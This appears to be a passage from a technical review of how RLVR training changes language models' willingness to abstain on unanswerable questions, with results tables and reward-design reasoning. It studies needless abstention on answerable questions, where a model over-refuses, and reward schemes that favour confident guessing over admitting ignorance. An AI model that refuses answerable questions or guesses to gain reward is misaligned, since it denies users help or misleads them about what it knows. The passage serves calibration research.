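Other tasks may need a much larger share of unanswerable questions. In *Omni-Persona*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to answer questions about people from photographs, voice clips and text. A question was unanswerable if the person didn't appear in that material. The model abstained on 39.6% of unanswerable questions before training, but on only 0.6% after RLVR on answerable questions alone. This is strong evidence that RLVR can remove abstention even when it starts out common. Training on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions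 raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 63.0%, but the model then answered only 24.3% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 43.0% after training on answerable questions alone.

In Oh and colleagues' main run, 37.5% of the training questions were unanswerable, yet abstention had fallen to 26.7% by the end. When they removed the reward for picking out the matching photograph or voice, abstention on unanswerable questions rose to 61.3%, but needless abstention also rose from 15% to 39%. The right share of unanswerable questions therefore depends on what else the training rewards, so a share taken from one study is only a starting point for another.

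### Supervised examples before reinforcement learning

If a model almost never abstains, developers can fine-tune it on written examples of abstention before reinforcement learning. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 4,600 worked examples, about half of them for unanswerable questions. They then ran 100 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems from SUM, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On the unanswerable problems, "I don't know" received a reward of 0.3, or 1.0 if the model also correctly explained what was missing. On answerable problems, abstaining received a reward of −1, while a wrong answer received 0.

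They also left out parts of the training to see what each contributed:

| Training | Accuracy on answerable questions | Needless abstention | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Supervised only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
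| Both, no unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The supervised stage barely changed how often the model abstained after reinforcement learning, but it greatly increased how often the model gave a correct explanation. Sampling frequency explains this well. With five rollouts per prompt, at the starting rates, a group would contain an abstention about 39% of the time, but a correctly explained abstention only about 3% of the time. (The starting rates come from the test questions, so they are only approximate for the training problems.) Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen plain abstention without the supervised stage, but good explanations were too rare to reinforce until the supervised examples had made them more common.

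The last row shows that including unanswerable questions lowered accuracy on answerable ones by ten points and raised needless abstention from 0.5% to 20.4%. The rise in needless abstention was much smaller relative to the untrained model, at less than two points. Without the penalty for needless abstention, the model abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions.

Jha and colleagues tested supervised training on MATH, where Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct had abstained too rarely for reinforcement learning alone to work. They first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the target answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems. A higher starting rate can therefore preserve abstention, but the result was poor. The model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% right and 34% wrong after reinforcement learning alone.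 It made 8 fewer errors per 100 problems but also gave 31 fewer correct answers, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is at least nearly four times the reward for a correct answer.

The model's attempted answers were also less reliable, with 57% correct instead of 66%. Random labels can teach a model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. Jha and colleagues also tried labelling only the questions that the original model had got wrong. The results were even worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong, apparently because the model was already abstaining in about 60% of its responses after fine-tuning. The two approaches used somewhat different rewards from the run without supervised training, and the test set had only about 100 problems, but the losses are large.

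Supervised training can also suppress abstention. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They mixed unanswerable questions into the GRPO stage, either from scratch or after fine-tuning the model on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The table gives the results on test questions that all have answers, so abstaining means that the model failed to find one:

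| Unanswerable share | From scratch: abstained | From scratch: correct | After successful examples: abstained | After successful examples: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

The same 30% share produced far too much abstention in one model and almost none in the other. Training kept average token entropy above a fixed minimum, but this evidently didn't protect abstention after the supervised stage.

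Failure to sample abstention is a natural but, again, incomplete explanation. When Zhang and colleagues instead gave the fine-tuned model a reward of 0.2 for every abstention, it came to abstain on 24% of the test questions, so it must have sampled abstention at least occasionally. That reward applied to every training question, which gave it more chances to take effect and also reduced the pressure against abstaining.

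### Do models learn to abstain on facts as well?

Song and colleagues argue that models trained on unanswerable mathematics learn to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, citing the models' high abstention rates on SelfAware. Those rates can't show this, because Song and colleagues used only the dataset's unanswerable questions and not the 2,337 answerable ones chosen to resemble them.

The starting abstention rate on SelfAware also depends heavily on the prompt and the scoring. In *Abstain-R1*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 71% of the same unanswerable questions without special training, while Song and colleagues found an average starting rate of at most 20% across their three sets.

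*Abstain-R1* provides better evidence because it includes answerable factual questions. On multiple-choice questions from PopQA, which cover both famous and obscure subjects, training raised abstention from 36% to 61% on unanswerable questions and from 9% to 12% on answerable ones. The model clearly became better at telling the two apart. On questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition, it abstained on 46% of unanswerable questions and 39% of answerable ones, so it could barely distinguish them. The supervised stage included general knowledge, so even the PopQA result doesn't show that training on mathematics alone transfers to factual questions.

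### Questions that only this model cannot answer

During training, a model may become able to answer questions it couldn't answer before, whereas a maths problem altered to be unanswerable stays unanswerable. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 80 questions that required searching for facts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 19% of the time, but a version trained with GRPO to give correct answers abstained only 4% of the time. Restoring abstention on questions the model can't answer requires labels that depend on what that model can currently answer.

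*TIAR* (2026) describes an approach that samples several responses to each training question and makes "I don't know" the correct answer if all of them are wrong. These labels can be wrong from the start, since a model that solves a question 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. They also go out of date as the model improves. *REIN* (2026) and *KARL* (2026) instead reward abstention according to whether any rollout in the current group is correct.

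Under this rule, abstention can reinforce itself. Suppose the model solves a question 30% of the time, and abstaining earns 0.5 if none of the other seven rollouts in the group succeeds. If all seven attempt an answer, they all fail only 8% of the time, so abstaining earns 0.04 on average and answering earns 0.30. If only one of the seven attempts an answer, it fails 70% of the time, so abstaining earns 0.35 on average, more than answering. The more the model abstains, the fewer successes there are in the group, and the more abstaining earns, even on questions the model can sometimes solve.

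Liu and colleagues saw excessive abstention with this same reward, so they changed when it applies. Early in training, they turn the abstention reward off unless the abstention rate drops below 5%. Once accuracy on a validation set stops improving, they turn it on, except for questions where the rollouts still give many different answers. They also resample a group up to twice if it contains neither a correct answer nor an abstention. With eight rollouts per attempt and an abstention rate of 1%, resampling raises the chance of sampling at least one abstention from 7.7% to as much as 21%.

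| Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Correct | Abstained | Accuracy of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no reward for abstaining | 45.1% | 0% | 45.1% |
| 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6% | 53.1% | 62.4% |
| 0.5 only if no rollout is correct | 37.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% |
| The same, with the timing rules | 44.8% | 16.8% | 52.8% |

The timing rules recovered nearly all the lost accuracy while keeping a useful amount of abstention. In the 14-billion-parameter model, abstention fell from 20% to 5% during the first 60 steps, then recovered to more than 25%. An early loss of abstention can therefore be reversed if the later reward favours abstention and enough examples remain. The abstentions were also selective, since the version trained without an abstention reward failed on about three-quarters of the declined questions, even with five attempts.

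Zhang and colleagues adjust the size of the reward instead. They first measure p, how often the model solves each question, and set the basic reward for abstaining to 1 − p^γ. With γ = 0.2, this is 0.21 for a question the model solves 30% of the time and 0.45 for one it solves 5% of the time. The reward then falls if the model abstains more often than these success rates would suggest, and rises if it abstains less often.

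With this method, the model that had trained on successful searches answered 52.9% of questions correctly and was right on 66.2% of its attempts. With a fixed reward of 0.2, the figures were 48.8% and 64.9%. The difference was much greater without the supervised stage, where a fixed reward of only 0.05 made the model abstain on 99.9% of questions, while the adaptive reward kept abstention at 25%. Zhang and colleagues chose the best γ from the reported test results, which may slightly inflate the adaptive reward's advantage but can't explain why it avoided the collapse.

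### Replaying earlier data

The order of training also matters because later stages can erase what models learned in earlier ones. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a KL penalty calculated on the current task doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its broader abilities. The paper instead uses replay, mixing data from other tasks into RLVR with weights that change during training. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) shows that models also lose the ability to solve problems they had already solved within the same training set. Revisiting these problems sooner helped models retain more of them, and the method improved GRPO's average accuracy on eight image-and-text benchmarks by 3.8 points.

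Replay doesn't always require stored data. In a small experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model generated its own replay text without any prompt, and training on that text eliminated forgetting of the earlier task. A KL penalty on the replayed text worked best.

These results concern abilities and solved problems, so applying them to abstention is an inference. Text that a model generates without a prompt would rarely contain an unanswerable question followed by a good abstention. To preserve abstention, a developer would do better to store unanswerable questions with the earlier model's abstentions and replay them throughout RLVR.

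### Choosing data for each kind of abstention

For questions that have no answer, the evidence favours mixing verified examples into RLVR, along with answerable versions that look similar. A 10% share is a reasonable starting point, to be raised only if the model still rarely abstains on unanswerable questions and lowered if needless abstention grows. A short supervised stage is worthwhile when the model very rarely produces the desired response, provided the examples show when to abstain.

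A bare "I don't know" is often not the most useful response to reward. For a question with a missing premise, *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks asking for the missing fact first, giving an answer that depends on it second, and abstaining third. If a question asks for a dog's dose without giving its weight, the second option would be to say that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram.

To find questions that the model being trained can't answer, developers should use ordinary questions with known answers and base the reward on the model's current success rate. Liu and colleagues' results support waiting until accuracy levels off before applying the full reward, while keeping abstention from disappearing.

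Training a model to abstain when a question is missing a condition can discourage it from abstaining when a valid question is too hard for it. In *Abstain-R1*, a model that can't solve a valid problem loses a point for admitting it and nothing for guessing. Song and colleagues give zero for both an admission and a wrong guess, so even a small chance of being right favours guessing. A model trained only in these ways may learn to notice missing conditions but still guess at valid questions it can't solve.
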